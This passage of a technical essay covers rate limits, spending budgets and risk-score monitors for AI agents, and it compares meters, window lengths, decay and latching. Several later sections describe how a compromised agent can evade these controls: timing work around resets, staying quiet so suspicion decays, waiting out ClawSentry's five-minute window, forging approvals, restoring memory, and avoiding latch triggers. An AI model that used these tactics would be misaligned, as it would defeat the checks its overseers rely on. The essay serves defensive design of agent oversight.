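A sliding log computes the rolling window exactly. It stores the time and charge of every admitted request. When a new request arrives, the program deletes the entries older than the window, adds up the rest and applies the usual rule. At 11:01 the log still holds the 100 requests from 10:59, so the program refuses new ones until 11:59, when the old entries drop out together and the agent can send another 100.

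With this meter, no hour contains more than 100 requests. *A comparison of the sliding window and the leaky bucket* (1995) defines the sliding window by this guarantee, as admitting at most a set number of arrivals in any interval of a set length. But the log can become large. If 10,000 agents may each make 10,000 calls a day, and each entry takes 16 bytes, the logs can grow to 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 160 kilobytes for fixed-window counters. The size doesn't matter for rare actions. A limit of 20 payments a day needs at most 20 entries, and the company probably keeps a record of its payments anyway.

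A version that uses less storage keeps one total per minute. For an hourly limit, the program adds up the current minute and the 60 before it. This sum always covers at least the last 60 minutes, so it's never too low, but each charge counts for up to a minute too long. The account needs 61 totals, however many requests the agent makes.

### The sliding-window counter

The sliding-window counter stores only two totals, P for the previous fixed window and C for the current one. It estimates the rolling sum by assuming that the previous window's charges arrived at an even pace. If f is the share of the current window that has passed, the estimate is

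S = P × (1 − f) + C.

At 11:01, f is 1/60 and the last hour still covers 59/60 of the previous window, so S is 98.3. One more request raises S to 99.3 and passes, but the next would raise it to 100.3, so the agent gets 101 requests through.

The estimate is wrong when charges arrive unevenly. If the agent had sent its first 100 requests at 10:01, none would fall within the last hour at 11:05, yet the estimate would be 91.7 and the program would admit only eight more. The estimate can also be too low, so that the program admits too many requests. The requests from 10:59 lose weight every minute although they all still lie within the last hour. By 11:58 they count as only 3.3, so the agent can have made 96 more, for a total of 196 in 59 minutes. In general, an interval of length t, no longer than the window, can contain up to L × (1 + t/W) requests. The worst case over a full hour is almost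 as bad as with fixed windows, but the agent can't fit the excess into two minutes.

### The token bucket

A token bucket stores a level and the time of the last update. The tokens are permits, not the pieces of text that language models process. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. When a request with charge c arrives, Δt after the last update, the program sets

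level = min(b, level + r × Δt).

If the level is at least c, it admits the request and subtracts c.

A full bucket of 100 tokens, refilled at 100 an hour, admits 100 requests at 10:59 and is then empty. By 11:01 it has gained 3.3 tokens, enough for three more requests, so the total is 103.

It's easy to work out the most that the bucket can admit in an interval of length t. At the start it holds at most b tokens, and during the interval it gains at most r × t. Every admitted request removes its charge, and the level never falls below zero. The charges admitted in the interval therefore add up to at most

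b + r × t.

For this bucket and an interval of one hour, the bound is 200. An agent can reach it by sending 100 requests at 10:59 and then one every 36 seconds until 11:59. A bucket of 100 refilled at 100 an hour limits the long-run average to 100 an hour but lets the agent exceed it once by 100. To guarantee at most 100 in any hour, the owner must choose b and r that add up to 100. A bucket of 50 refilled at 50 an hour does this, but it lowers the long-run average to 50 an hour. A sliding log gives the same guarantee while allowing a long-run average of 100 an hour.

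The purchasing agent's limit of 250 dollars a day could be metered with a bucket that holds 250 dollars and refills at 250 dollars a day, or about 10.42 dollars an hour. If the bucket is full at 9:00 and the agent places 90-dollar orders at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, the bucket holds about 80 dollars after the second order and about 91 dollars by 11:00, so the third order passes. The agent has then spent 270 dollars in two hours, although the owner might well describe the bucket as a daily limit of 250.

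Two buckets can limit both short bursts and longer totals. If the owner adds a 10-token bucket, refilled at two tokens a minute, alongside the 100-token bucket, the agent can send 10 requests at 10:59 and four more at 11:01. The program should check both buckets before it subtracts from either. Otherwise, a request blocked by the small bucket can still use up tokens in the large one.

### The leaky bucket

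A leaky bucket works the other way round. It starts empty, each admitted request pours in its charge, and the contents leak out at the rate r. If x is the level, the program sets

x = max(0, x − r × Δt)

and admits the request if x + c ≤ b, after which it adds c to x.

This is the token bucket rule in another form. Let the number of tokens be b − x, the empty space in the leaky bucket. As x leaks towards zero, b − x rises towards b at the same rate. The condition x + c ≤ b is the same as c ≤ b − x, which means there are enough tokens. Adding c to x subtracts c from b − x. A token bucket and a leaky bucket that start with matching levels therefore make the same decision on every request, so the leaky bucket also admits 103.

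For any interval ending now, the excess is the total charged minus what the rate r would have allowed. If the bucket started empty, its level x is the largest excess over all such intervals. This one number is therefore enough to check the bound b + r × t for every past interval at once, and an agent that would never exceed the bound gets no refusals.

Implementations differ on whether refused requests count. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jonathan Turner described a leaky bucket in which every packet raises a counter, and the network discards the packet if the counter then exceeds a threshold. Taken literally, this means discarded packets also raise the counter. If refused calls count and the bucket leaks 100 calls an hour, an agent that retries every second keeps raising the level and stays blocked for as long as it retries. If only admitted calls count, one retry succeeds every 36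 seconds. The later network standards count only admitted packets.

Some programs use the term leaky bucket for a queue that requests leave at the rate r. The program delays excess requests instead of refusing them, unless the queue is full. With room for 100 requests and one departure every 36 seconds, the queue accepts every request at 10:59. Three have left by 11:01, so the program accepts three more and refuses the other 97. The queue accepts the same 103 requests as the meter, but the last one leaves at about 12:01. This smooths the load on a mail server, but a delayed action can be out of date when it runs. For example, an order that waits an hour may go out at a price that no longer applies.

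### The generic cell rate algorithm

Asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), a network technology of the 1990s, sends data in equal-sized packets called cells. Its standards define a customer's limit with the generic cell rate algorithm, which stores a single time for each account. The standard from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2004) gives the algorithm in two forms, a leaky bucket and a schedule of arrival times.

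The schedule form has two settings. T is the interval between requests at the permitted rate, and τ is how early a request may come. The stored value is the theoretical arrival time (TAT), when the next request would be due if the agent kept exactly to the schedule. A request that arrives at time t fails if t < TAT − τ. Otherwise the program admits it and sets

TAT = max(t, TAT) + T.

For 100 requests an hour, T is 36 seconds, and a tolerance of 99 × 36 seconds (59 minutes 24 seconds) matches a bucket of 100. The burst at 10:59 moves TAT forward by 100 steps of 36 seconds, to 11:59. At 11:01, the earliest acceptable time is 10:59:36, so the next request passes. Each admitted request makes that time 36 seconds later. After three it is 11:01:24, so the program refuses the rest, and the total is again 103.

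TAT is also the time at which the matching leaky bucket will next be empty, so the bucket's level is r × (TAT − t) whenever TAT is in the future. The max in the update stops an idle agent from saving up unlimited credit. Without it, an agent that sent no requests for a day could then send more than 2,400 at once, because TAT would be 24 hours in the past.

ATM Forum's *Traffic Management Specification Version 4.0*, an industry standard from 1996, separates the definition of a limit from its enforcement. One algorithm determines which cells conform, but a network may police its customers with a different one, provided that those who comply still get the service they agreed to. The standard also allows for some cells to fail even under ideal conditions, so a connection can comply without every cell conforming. A company whose agents use several services could likewise write one definition of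 its limit and enforce it with different meters. It would also be reasonable not to treat every refusal as a sign that an agent is misbehaving.

### Unequal charges

With charges in dollars or tokens, the window meters add c instead of 1, and the buckets subtract or pour in c. In the generic cell rate algorithm, a charge of c takes up c/r of time on the schedule. The program admits the request if

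max(t, TAT) + c/r ≤ t + b/r,

and then sets TAT to the left-hand side. With c = 1, this is the same as the rule for equal requests.

A request with a charge above b can never pass, even when the bucket is full. With a bucket of 100 dollars, a 150-dollar order needs someone's approval or a larger bucket, however long the agent waits. A large charge that does fit can still wait indefinitely if smaller ones keep using up the tokens. If a bucket refills at 100 dollars an hour and the agent makes a steady stream of 5-dollar purchases, the level may never reach the 80 dollars needed for a larger order. The owner can give large orders their own account or hold back small ones while a large order is waiting.

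### Charges that arrive late

The charge for a model call isn't certain until the call ends, so a simple meter admits a call while the account is within its limit and adds the true charge afterwards. A token bucket's level can then fall below zero, and the agent has to wait until the level is positive again. If calls run one at a time and no charge exceeds m, the total in an interval of length t stays below b + r × t + m. Calls that run in parallel can each add their own excess, which is the reason to reserve an amount in advance, as a later section explains.

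The gateway described in *Spend limits*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, records the cost of each request when it is complete, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. The sample alert in the documentation for MLflow, an open-source tool for managing AI models and their use, lists spending of $523.40 against a limit of $500.

Late charges also create a problem for fixed windows. Suppose a daily budget resets at midnight and a call runs from 23:58 to 00:03. If the program charges the call to the day it ends, an agent can start many calls just before midnight, while the first day's budget still has room, and their costs will all fall on the second day's budget. Charging the call to the day it starts avoids this, but the first day's total can then rise after midnight, when it is too late to refuse any calls.

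Another method is to charge an estimate first and correct it later. In a sliding log, the program can replace the old entry, but with a counter it has to track which window the estimate belonged to. With a token bucket, the program returns the difference, but part of it may be lost if the bucket has refilled in the meantime. If the estimate was 40 tokens and the true charge 10, a full bucket has no room for the 30 that should be returned. The meter is then slightly stricter than intended, which is safer than being too lenient.

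### Memory and accuracy

The table compares the meters for a limit of 100 requests an hour. The leaky bucket and the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) admit the same requests as the token bucket, but GCRA stores only one number.

| Meter | Stored for each account | Admitted at 10:59 and 11:01 | Most in any two minutes | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-window counter | One total and a start time | 200 | 200 | 200 |
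| Sliding log | Up to 100 times and charges | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sliding-window counter | Two totals and a start time | 101 | 103 | 199 |
| Token bucket of 100 | A level and a time | 103 | 103 | 200 |

A log, or the version with minute totals, is best for payments, deletions and other actions where the owner needs to know the most that can happen in an hour or a day. A bucket is good enough for model calls and tokens, because a moderate excess costs little and agents naturally work in bursts. Fixed windows suit budgets that have to match an accounting period. A rolling 30-day total is little help to finance staff comparing the gateway's total with the provider's monthly invoice.

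### What services offer

Money budgets on commercial gateways mostly use fixed windows. MLflow's budgets reset at midnight UTC, on Sundays or on the first of the month. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* describes a monthly limit on each engineer's key, with an email alert at $300 and a block at $400 until the next month. It also describes a limit of 500 requests a minute to catch runaway agents.

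Cloudflare (2026) announced in June that dollar limits on its gateway can be daily, weekly or monthly, with a window that either rolls or resets at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting* describes the same choice between rolling and fixed windows for requests. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives the example of a limit of 200 dollars a day per user. If that limit resets at midnight, a user's agent can spend 400 dollars in the minutes around midnight. With an exact rolling window, it can spend only 200 in any 24 hours, apart from late charges. Cloudflare describes its cost figures as best-effort estimates and refers customers to the provider for exact amounts.

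Some products use a window to limit spending and a bucket to limit speed. In agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits*, each key can have a budget in dollars or tokens over a fixed window, and separate rate limits use a token bucket. The rate limits count only tokens, so an owner who uses them to cap spending has to convert dollars into tokens, and the conversion becomes inaccurate when prices or the model changes. The fixed windows align with the Unix epoch, the start of 1970 in UTC. That day was a Thursday, so a seven-day window aligned this way would begin on a Thursday.

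Anthropic limits its customers' requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute with token buckets, which refill continuously up to the limit, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. After a quiet spell, a bucket of 2 million input tokens that refills at 2 million a minute would by itself admit up to 4 million in one minute. However, Anthropic may enforce a limit over shorter periods, for example 60 requests a minute as one a second. An agent that sends 60 requests at once can then have some refused, even though it has stayed within 60 for the minute.

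For its rate limits, Anthropic estimates input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the figure while the request runs, but counts output tokens as the model produces them. Cached input usually doesn't count towards the limit, though Anthropic still bills for it, so an owner can't treat the rate limit as a budget for total input. If 80 per cent of the input comes from the cache, for example, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total.

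A further limit, the ramp limit, restricts how fast usage may grow. Anthropic takes the organisation's highest recent usage per minute on a model and allows a fixed step above it, up to the ordinary rate limit. An agent that suddenly starts hundreds of subagents can hit the ramp limit while still far below the ordinary rate limit. The ramp limit falls after a period of lower use, so how large a burst an agent can make depends on how busy the organisation has been.

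Anthropic caps spending over a fixed calendar month. The caps for its standard tiers are 500, 1,000 and 200,000 dollars, and an organisation that reaches its cap loses access until midnight UTC on the first of the next month. An organisation on the lowest of these tiers could therefore spend 500 dollars late on the last day of a month and another 500 early the next morning.

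## How long the window should be

The window should depend on how long the harm lasts. Anthropic caps spending by calendar month, which makes sense for a monthly bill, but harm isn't tied to a billing period. If an agent writes wrong addresses into 100 customer records today, those records will still be wrong tomorrow, when a daily limit would allow another 100 bad records.

### Noticing, repairing and doing nothing

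Suppose staff compare the addresses with delivery records every 30 days and correct any errors within two days. A wrong address then stays in the database for at most 32 days, although it could stay for years if nobody corrected it. A rolling window of 32 days keeps the number of wrong addresses at or below the limit, because the agent must have made every remaining error in the past 32 days. If the limit were 100 a day instead, up to 3,200 addresses could be wrong at once.

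If the owner stops the agent at the first sign of trouble, the window only needs to cover the time it takes to notice an error, because no new errors appear during the repair. An owner who tolerates some errors and keeps the agent running needs a window that also covers the repair time. For example, a one-hour window is far too short for a company that notices each error within an hour but has a three-week backlog of corrections.

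In two cases, the window should depend on how long harm lasts if nobody acts. The first is harm that ends by itself before anyone notices, such as when too many queries slow a server for a few minutes. The second is harm that the owner can't rely on noticing or repairing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the chance of detecting harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If staff catch 80 per cent of errors in time and can repair 75 per cent of those, they undo 60 per cent. An attacker can also suppress logs and act faster than the repairs, so the chance of undoing the harm falls as the losses grow. A window based on normal repair times is therefore too short for an attack.

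### Harm that outlasts the window

Errors often disappear gradually. Suppose customers and staff correct half of the remaining wrong addresses every week. The errors then have a half-life of seven days, and the share remaining after t days is e^(−kt), where k = ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 per day.

In the worst case, the agent uses up its limit L at once at the start of every window of length W. Just after the first burst there are L errors. By the second burst, L × e^(−kW) of them remain, and the agent adds another L. Writing q for e^(−kW), the total after n bursts is

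L × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = L × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q).

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks to zero and the peak approaches

L / (1 − e^(−kW)).

With a limit of 100 a day, the peak approaches about 1,061 errors. Reaching half of that takes a week, so a week's trial would make the limit look twice as safe as it is. With a limit of 100 every 30 days, the peak approaches about 105. If the windows are fixed, the boundary effect can add up to one more L.

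Most of the difference between 1,061 and 105 comes from the amount of work allowed, since 100 a day is 3,000 in 30 days. If the owner allowed 3,000 every 30 days, the peak would be about 3,160, higher than the 1,061 under the daily limit. A longer window is therefore not safer in itself, but it brings the limit closer to the peak, which is the most harm that can exist at one time. The peak is twice the limit when the window equals one half-life, and only 10 per cent above it when the window is about 3.5 half-lives.

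An owner who knows the half-life can also keep a short window and lower the limit. To hold the peak at 1,000 errors, the limit has to be 1,000 × (1 − e^(−kW)). The table gives this limit for three windows and the peak that would follow if the half-life were really 28 days:

| Window | Limit per window | Errors allowed in 30 days | Peak if the half-life is 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 94 | 2,820 | about 3,840 |
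| 7 days | 500 | about 2,140 | about 3,140 |
| 30 days | 949 | 949 | about 1,810 |

The daily limit allows three times as much activity as the 30-day limit for the same peak, and it prevents a burst of 949 errors in one day. But it depends much more on an accurate half-life.

### Permanent harm

If harm never fades, k is zero and each window adds another L, so the formula has no finite value. An agent allowed to delete 100 files a day without a backup can destroy 36,500 in a year. A longer window slows the growth but doesn't stop it, since a limit of 100 deletions a year still allows 1,000 in ten years. Only a lifetime total, which never falls with time, bounds permanent harm.

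Partial repair doesn't remove the problem. If staff can undo only 60 per cent of the damage, a limit of 100 errors a day still allows 14,600 permanent errors in a year.

Under a lifetime limit of 200 unrecoverable deletions, a careful agent that makes one a week must stop after just under four years, however well it has worked. Its owner must then retire it or have someone authorise more deletions. A lifetime limit is tolerable for rare actions, such as destroying the last copy of a file, but impractical for anything an agent does every day.

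### Two windows for dangerous substances

Workplace safety rules have dealt with lasting harm for much longer, and they often apply two windows at once. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the average concentration of hazardous substances in the air workers breathe, usually over eight hours and over 15 minutes. According to HSE's *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits* (2018), the short limits help prevent effects such as eye irritation, which can follow a few minutes of exposure.

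The general limits for carbon monoxide are 20 parts per million over eight hours and 100 over 15 minutes. The eight-hour limit alone would let a worker breathe 640 parts per million for 15 minutes if the air was clean for the rest of the shift. If only the 15-minute limit applied, the worker could breathe 100 parts per million all day, five times the eight-hour limit.

The only listed limit for chlorine is 0.5 parts per million over 15 minutes, and the only one for benzene, which can cause cancer, is 1 part per million over eight hours. For benzene, HSE recommends a short-term limit of three times the long-term figure. Employers must also reduce exposure to substances that cause cancer as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit. This matters because an eight-hour average doesn't restrict how many days a person works with the substance.

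An eight-hour exposure limit is also based on workers having time to recover between shifts. Safe Work Australia, a national policy body, requires employers to consider whether to adjust such a limit for longer shifts, which increase exposure and leave less time to recover. Employers must not adjust the short-term and peak limits. An agent that works around the clock has no gap between shifts. A company that copies a limit from its human staff, such as 50 refunds per working day, should check whether that limit depends on colleagues having evenings and weekends to catch mistakes.

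### Radiation and flight time

For people who work with radiation, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of at most 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. Radiation protection assumes that the added risk of cancer rises with the total dose and doesn't fade. The five-year average also limits the lifetime dose, since 50 years at the limit come to 1,000 millisieverts. A worker can still receive more than 20 in an unusual year, such as one with a major reactor repair, but the yearly cap prevents them from receiving the whole five-year allowance of 100 in one year. The yearly cap alone would allow 250 in five years.

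Airline pilots have limits on several time scales because tiredness builds up. In the United States, eCFR's *Cumulative limitations*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, limits a pilot to 100 hours of flying in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and 1,000 hours in any 365 consecutive days. Duty time, which includes some work on the ground, may not exceed 60 hours in any 168 hours (one week) or 190 in any 672. Each longer window is stricter than the shorter one repeated, since four weeks at 60 hours would allow 240 hours of duty, and thirteen 28-day periods at 100 hours would allow 1,300 hours of flying.

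AviationPros' *FAA Issues Final Rule on Pilot Fatigue* explains the weekly and 28-day limits as a response to cumulative fatigue. The rule also limits flying to eight or nine hours in a duty period and requires ten hours of rest beforehand, so a pilot can't use up the monthly hours in a few exhausting days. The yearly limit is harder to explain by fatigue, since a pilot is unlikely to still be tired from a flight eleven months earlier. It may serve more to limit overall workload.

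In another US rule, for some domestic flights, a short window fixes a weakness in a longer one. According to eCFR, the rule limits pilots to 1,000 flight hours in a calendar year, 100 in a calendar month and 30 in any seven consecutive days. With the monthly limit alone, a pilot could fly 200 hours in the four weeks around the end of a month. The seven-day limit reduces this to 120.

### An attacker who spreads out the campaign

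Budget resets also help an attacker who is willing to wait. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a campaign against their purchasing fleet, spread over three budget windows. When the budget reset at the end of each window, the attacker got 72 per cent of the campaign through. A single flat limit over the whole period, set at 1.5 times the company's tolerance, or 375,000 dollars, either stopped work or had no effect.

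The reason is probably that the fleet's ordinary orders use about 85 per cent of each window's budget, or 637,500 dollars over three windows. At that rate, a flat limit of 375,000 dollars would run out during the second window. A limit high enough for all the ordinary orders, say 700,000 dollars, would be only about 7 per cent below the 750,000 that three separate windows allow, and an attacker could take much of it.

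Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend short windows against bursts and longer ones against campaigns, but they didn't test the two together. A longer second limit would help more if ordinary work used less of each day's allowance. If ordinary orders took only 30 per cent of it, they would total 225,000 dollars over three days. A three-day limit of 375,000 dollars would leave room for them and allow half the 750,000 that daily limits alone permit.

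A campaign can also build up progress that a budget doesn't count. An attacker who obtains a password on Monday still has it on Tuesday, after the daily count resets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of what tests can prove about repeated attempts, compares attacks in which the agent starts over after each failure with attacks in which it keeps its progress. The same test record supported a safety claim for up to 169 attempts in the first case but only 10 in the second.

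Suppose an attack needs four steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt. The attacker needs about 100 million attempts on average if every failure erases all progress, but only about 400 if progress remains. At 20 attempts a day, 400 attempts take 20 days. A daily limit therefore protects much better if the system also discards whatever an agent gained during the day, for example by replacing its passwords and rebuilding its working environment.

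### Difficulties with long windows

Persistence is often unknown. A company can look at its correction records to see how long past errors lasted, but those records leave out the errors that nobody found, so the estimates and any window based on them tend to be too short. In the table above, a true half-life four times the estimate raised the peak almost fourfold under the daily limit but less than twofold under the 30-day limit. If the estimate is little better than a guess, the longer window is the safer choice.

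One account may also cover actions whose effects last for different lengths of time. Suppose an agent starts test servers, which a nightly clean-up switches off, and signs supply contracts, which last a year. A daily window lets contracts pile up, while a yearly window can stop the agent from starting a server because of servers that were switched off months ago. Separate accounts solve this, though every extra limit adds interruptions. The owner could instead multiply each charge by the number of days the harm lasts, so that a one-day server adds 1 point and a one-year contract adds 365. One contract then uses as much of the budget as 365 servers, which makes sense only if a day of each is equally harmful.

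The first problem owners will notice is that one burst can leave an agent idle for weeks. With a limit of 100 changes in any 30 days, an agent that makes 100 on the first morning can't make another until day 31. A second limit of 10 a day would spread the changes over at least ten days and give staff more time to spot a mistake, but after 100 changes the agent would still have to wait for the first ones to leave the window. If the burst was legitimate, the owner may permanently raise the 30-day limit, which weakens the protection against slow accumulation.

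### Five hours and a week

Subscriptions to coding agents also combine a short window with a long one. On the Plus and Business Standard plans for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, usage counts against both a five-hour and a weekly allowance, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. The periods can end at different times, so a user may have the whole weekly allowance left but only a tenth of the five-hour one. The Pro plans have only a weekly allowance. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes a similar pair of limits on most of its paid plans. Verified accounts on the Ultra plan have no five-hour limit.

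These limits ration computing power, and using it does no lasting harm, so the persistence of harm doesn't explain why the window is a week. OpenAI had removed the shorter, five-hour limit and restored it for Plus subscribers on 25 August 2026. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports two reasons from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. The limit helps the company manage its computing capacity, and new or occasional users had often used up their weekly allowance by accident.

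A limit that is too tight over a short window interrupts work without doing much to pace it. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that, after OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex, one Plus subscriber complained of using up the five-hour allowance by analysing two files. The subscriber then used a reset, and a quarter of the new allowance was gone within seven minutes. At that pace, a full allowance lasts 28 minutes, and the user must then wait about four and a half hours or pay for more.

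## Decay, resets and clearance

When a Codex subscriber uses a reset, the allowance is full again. This does no harm, because the old count measured only how much computing power the subscriber had used. But if the service had blocked the account because someone seemed to have stolen the password, a reset shouldn't lift the block, since it gives no evidence of who is now using the account.

### Used allowance and evidence of trouble

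The used part of a budget may fall over time if what the budget protects is replenished or repaired. For example, a company receives new income each month, servers have new capacity each minute, and staff gradually correct wrong addresses. If the loss is permanent, as with files deleted without a backup, the count shouldn't fall.

Evidence that something is wrong, such as a forged approval or an altered memory file, needs a different rule. Whether quiet time weakens it depends on how the agent would behave if the suspicion were true. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that an attacker controls an agent at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If a controlled agent would do something suspicious in 30 per cent of its rounds and an uncompromised agent never would, each quiet round multiplies the odds by 0.7, and after four they are about even. But an attacker who knows this can keep the agent quiet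 on purpose. Quiet rounds are then equally likely whether or not the agent is controlled, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Decay suits faults that soon show up again if they persist, such as an unreliable tool, but it fails against an opponent who can wait for the total to decay.

Old evidence can become less relevant when an agent is repaired. If the owner has replaced the agent's passwords and restored its memory from a clean copy, an altered file from last month is weak evidence about the agent today. The repair is the reason to discount the file, and the file's age is only a rough substitute for it. Points on driving licences expire by date, which makes some sense because drivers can learn from a penalty, but an agent with the same model, memory and permissions as a month ago has had no comparable chance to change.

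Risk points can mix records of use with records of suspicion. Suppose an owner assigns 9 points to a contract and 20 to a forged approval, and all points expire after 30 days. The forgery then stops counting on day 31, even if nobody has investigated it. Keeping separate totals for use and suspicion avoids this.

### What can lower a count

Besides the date, four other events can trigger a fall. They differ in who controls them:

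| Trigger | Who controls it | What an agent can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A date, such as the first of the month | The owner, who sets the calendar | It can time its work to use two limits around the reset |
| A new session | Often the agent itself, or anyone who can start one | A fresh count whenever it wants one |
| Idle time | The agent, by pausing | A full limit after each pause, at almost no cost |
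| Proof of repair | Whoever supplies the proof | Credit for a false report, or for repairing damage it caused for that purpose |
| A person's decision | The person with the authority to decide | Approval after repeated requests or a misleading explanation |

A date is the safest automatic trigger for resetting an allowance because the agent can't bring it forward. No automatic trigger is safe for clearing evidence, since an agent can wait for a date and cause most of the other triggers itself.

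*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, bases part of its risk score on the number of recent high-risk events in a session and on unusually frequent calls, such as ten calls to one tool within five seconds. It applies time limits to both. A short window suits call frequency, because a burst need not be counted after it ends. But in the benchmark configuration the monitor also discards high-risk events after 300 seconds, so an agent can remove them from this part of the score by waiting slightly longer than five minutes. The operator can choose a longer period, and the monitor gives a critical rating to any command it recognises as highly dangerous, whatever the count.

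Restoring a backup can also lower a count. If a program stores the budget's total in the agent's memory, restoring yesterday's memory restores yesterday's total. LoopHarness, the control system that Wu and colleagues built around an agent's loop, prevents this by restoring only the memory log, not the counters. It also signs the counters with a key the agent doesn't have, so it can detect tampering.

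### How long an attacker has to wait

LoopHarness keeps a risk score, and Wu and colleagues proved how quickly such a score stops protecting if it decays. Let s be the score after the latest round and r the size of any new evidence in the next round. With a decay factor g between 0 and 1, the new score is

max(r, g × s).

The system blocks a risky action as long as the score is at or above a threshold t. Suppose evidence of size p arrives, where p is at least t and at least as large as what remains of the earlier score. The score is then p. If no more evidence follows, each round multiplies it by g, so after k rounds it is p × gᵏ. The action becomes available again in the first round in which

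p × gᵏ < t.

Taking logarithms gives k > log(p/t) / log(1/g). The direction of the inequality changes because log g is negative. The smallest whole number that satisfies it is

k = floor(log(p/t) / log(1/g)) + 1,

where floor means rounding down.

For p = 0.8, t = 0.5 and g = 0.7, the fraction is about 1.32, so the action reopens after two rounds. The score is 0.56 after one round, still above the threshold, and 0.392 after two. If p is below t/g, about 0.71, the action reopens after one round, as it would if the system kept no score.

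Slower decay gives limited protection. The wait is 5 rounds with g = 0.9 and 47 with g = 0.99, which is under an hour for an agent that completes a round every minute. Stronger evidence also helps little, since doubling p at g = 0.7 adds only about two rounds. The wait doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the evidence arrives in round 1 of 1,000 and the action becomes available again two rounds later, the attacker can use the action in 998 rounds.

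Wu and colleagues apply the decay only once per round, because applying it at every phase would make the score fall faster. But an agent can still shorten the wait if it can start rounds that contain no work.

Because the formula takes the larger of two numbers, the score also doesn't add up weak evidence. A hundred observations of 0.4 leave the score at 0.4. LoopHarness therefore has a separate budget for suspicious irreversible actions, and the count against that budget never falls during a run.

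### The matched test

Wu and colleagues tested the formula on 200 series of ten tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. Early in each series, the system recorded evidence of size 0.8, which blocked one later task. One, two or four quiet rounds then passed before the agent reached that task, and the attack succeeded if the agent carried it out. They compared three ways of updating the score while leaving the rest of the system unchanged:

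| Quiet rounds | Attack success, no carry-over | Score with decay | Attack success, decay | Attack success, latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.560 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 0.392 | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.193 | 97.5% | 0% |

With decay, the block held after one round and failed after two, as the formula predicts. The latch kept the score at 0.8 throughout.

The evidence, threshold and decay factor were all fixed in advance, so the timing can be calculated from them. The test shows that the block works in a running system with real model calls, and that the agent normally carries out the task once the block is gone. The blocked task was an ordinary one from the benchmark, so the 97 per cent figure measures how often the agent got past the block, not how often it did harm. Wu and colleagues ran the test once, with one choice of models.

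A score also needs a component to enforce it. When Wu and colleagues removed the component that enforces the block, attack success rose to 97 per cent, although the system still kept the latched score.

### The cost of a latch

In LoopHarness, a latch sets g to 1 from the moment certain rules detect a violation, such as a work item with a forged origin, a rejected task that returns without new approval, or tampering with stored memory. A high risk score alone doesn't set the latch, and neither does uncertainty in the model that reviews the agent's work. A large authorised deletion doesn't set it either, because an action can have serious effects without being suspicious.

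These restrictions reduce false alarms, but if the evidence doesn't trigger any of the rules, the score decays as before and the two-round wait applies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's main way around the latch is to avoid triggering the rules.

An attacker can also set the latch to stop the agent from working. In a test where this was the attacker's only aim, LoopHarness did not complete the full set of tasks in any run. The agent completed the full set in every run without any of LoopHarness's added controls, as LoopHarness did when nobody attacked it. One blocked task is enough to make a set incomplete, so the result doesn't show that all work stopped. The system also recorded no forced halt, the event that would have alerted an operator, so it could have kept blocking tasks without anyone knowing that it needed help.

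In the matched test, agents completed 95.5 to 97.5 per cent of the target tasks in comparison runs without an attack, with or without the latch. Those runs contained no risk evidence, so they don't measure the latch's effect after a false alarm.

False alarms are unavoidable in a long run. If each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting the latch by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 independent rounds is about 63 per cent. An agent that runs for months will therefore need someone to release the latch.

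A permanent latch is easier to accept in a short conversation. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence against users who try to talk a chatbot into harmful answers over several turns. Once the defence judges a conversation malicious, it refuses to continue. The paper argues that later messages probably belong to the same attack, and that judging each one again would give the attacker more chances to find a wording that passes. A wrongly blocked user can open a new chat, though so can an attacker. The owner of a purchasing agent can't start over as easily, because the agent's open orders and supplier records would remain.

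### What a clearance needs

Wu and colleagues didn't build a way to release the latch. They conclude that release should require an explicit, authenticated decision with a specific scope, not just the passage of time. Other parts of their system suggest how such a decision could work.

The decision to clear a latch needs to come from a named authority whom the agent can't impersonate, and it must come after the event it concerns. In one tested attack, a rejected task returned with an approval issued before the rejection. The attack succeeded in 97.5 per cent of 200 runs without the check on incoming work, and never with it. A clearance should likewise be dated after the latch was set, or an agent could reuse last month's approval.

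A clearance should have a narrow scope. LoopHarness accepts an approval only if one signed record covers both the type of action and its destination. Otherwise an agent could combine one record's permission to pay invoices with a bank account mentioned in another. A clearance could also specify which alarm it responds to and when it expires.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices sets off an alarm because someone has changed a supplier's bank details without approval. The financial controller phones the supplier on a known number, restores the correct details and allows payments to that supplier again. If a second supplier's details had also changed, payments to that supplier would stay blocked. Clearing the alarm wouldn't refill the agent's payment budget, because the money has already been paid out.

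The record should state who decided to clear the alarm, when, and what they checked. It should be kept alongside the original alarm, so that a reviewer who sees the same alarm a month later knows it is the second. Without this history, an attacker could trigger the alarm repeatedly and hope that staff begin to clear it by habit.

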